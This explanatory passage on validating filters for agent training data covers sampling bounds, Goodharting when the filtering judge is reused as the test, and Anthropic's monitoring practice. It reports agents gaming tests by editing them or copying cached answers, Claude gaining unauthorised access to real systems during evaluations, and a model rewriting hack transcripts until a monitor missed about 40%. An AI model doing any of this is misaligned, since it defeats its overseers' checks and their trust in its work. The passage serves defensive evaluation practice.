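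The general version is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the defect rate p at about 3/n after n clean samples. It follows from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so np ≈ 3. A bound of 0.1% needs 3,000 clean samples. If the reader finds one defect in 300 samples, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

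A rate below 1% can still mean many bad trajectories. The cascade in the example keeps about 9,535 trajectories, of which about 72 (0.76%) are bad, and a random sample of 300 would have a 10% chance of containing none of them. Whether 1% is acceptable also depends on the defect. In Countdown-Code, about 1.2% of the training examples were hacks, and that was enough to make a student model cheat after reinforcement learning. A random sample of 300 would have included at least one of those hacks 97% of the time, but the reader would still have had to recognise it.

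The bound depends on what share of defects the reader notices. If the reader notices only 80%, a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of about 1.25%. The sample also has to be random. Reading the 300 most suspicious trajectories is a good way to find problems, but the result can't be turned into a defect rate with this formula. Ten attempts at the same task count for less than ten attempts at different tasks, because they are likely to share defects.

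The sample has to come from the complete set as well. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for cases where Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found three. An AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident. No random sample of the 141,000, however large, could have included that incident. For a training filter, the safest source is the final file that the student will train on, because the filter's own log may be incomplete.

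### Why the filter can't also be the test

After training, a developer might run the same judge on the student's trajectories to check whether the defect is gone, but this will usually overstate the improvement.

Suppose a pool contains 400 trajectories in which the agent edits the tests and 100 in which it copies the answer from a cached file. The judge catches 95% of the test edits but only 10% of the copying, so it flags 390 of the 500. Filtering removes those and leaves 20 test edits and 90 cases of copying. If the student attempts the same number of tasks and cheats in the same proportions, it will cheat about 110 times. The judge will flag only 19 of the test edits and 9 of the cases of copying, or 28 in total.

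| | Before filtering | After filtering | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cheating | 500 | 110 | 78% |
| Cheating that the judge flags | 390 | 28 | 93% |

The filter did help, but measuring its effect with the same judge exaggerates the improvement, because most of the remaining cases are ones that judge can't detect. A second detector that caught 60% of each kind would flag fewer cases at first, but its count would fall by the correct proportion, from 300 to 66. A mediocre detector that wasn't used for filtering can therefore measure the change more accurately than the better judge used to filter.

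Another round of filtering widens the gap between the measured and actual fall in cheating. If the same judge filters the student's trajectories for the next student, about 82 cases of cheating remain, and the judge flags nine. Cheating appears to have fallen by 98% from the original level, but it has actually fallen by 84%.

In its update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls this problem "Goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. A model trained on an alignment evaluation may learn to do well on that evaluation without behaving any better elsewhere. Anthropic warns that repeatedly adjusting the training and checking the same evaluation can have a similar effect, even if the model is never trained on the evaluation itself.

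The company's remedy resembles the division of data into training, validation and test sets. Its monitoring and audits act as the test set, and developers don't train against them or use them to tune a fix. When an audit finds a problem, developers build a small, fixed evaluation that recreates it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that differs from both. For the file-deletion filter, developers would use one judge to select trajectories, a fixed set of tasks to tune the filter, and a different detector on new tasks for the final test.

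The separation was not complete for Mythos Preview. The April 2026 version of the update states that Anthropic also used its tools for monitoring reinforcement learning to filter the fine-tuning data, and that it doesn't directly train against those monitors. Both statements can be true if "train against" means rewarding the model when the monitors flag nothing, but the worked example shows that filtering alone is enough to weaken a monitor as a test. Filtering puts less pressure on the monitor than a reward does, since it only selects among existing trajectories and doesn't encourage the model to search for ones the monitor would miss.

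Anthropic also tested whether a deliberate search could evade the monitor. It had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make them less noticeable. A single attempt lowered the detection rates but left every hack above the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard on the monitor because it doesn't train against the monitor. A developer who generates many trajectories and keeps only those that the judge accepts also selects for hacks that the judge misses, though less strongly.

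Anthropic's rule against training on the model's private reasoning had two exceptions. Some of the fine-tuning data had passed through filters with access to earlier models' reasoning. A technical error also gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidents can leave developers badly misled by their own evaluations. Anthropic judged the overall risk of Goodharting for this model to be low, but was unsure how much the error had affected the model's reasoning.

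Developers also need to check that their policies for keeping tests out of the training data have worked. Anthropic uses canary strings to exclude public test sets. These are unique pieces of text that developers place in a document so that a program can find and remove every copy. Yet The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Claude's review of the company's August 2026 risk report, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into training. Anthropic called the criticism fair. A developer can guard against this by searching the final training file for the test tasks themselves, since shortening or reformatting a trajectory may have removed its canary string.
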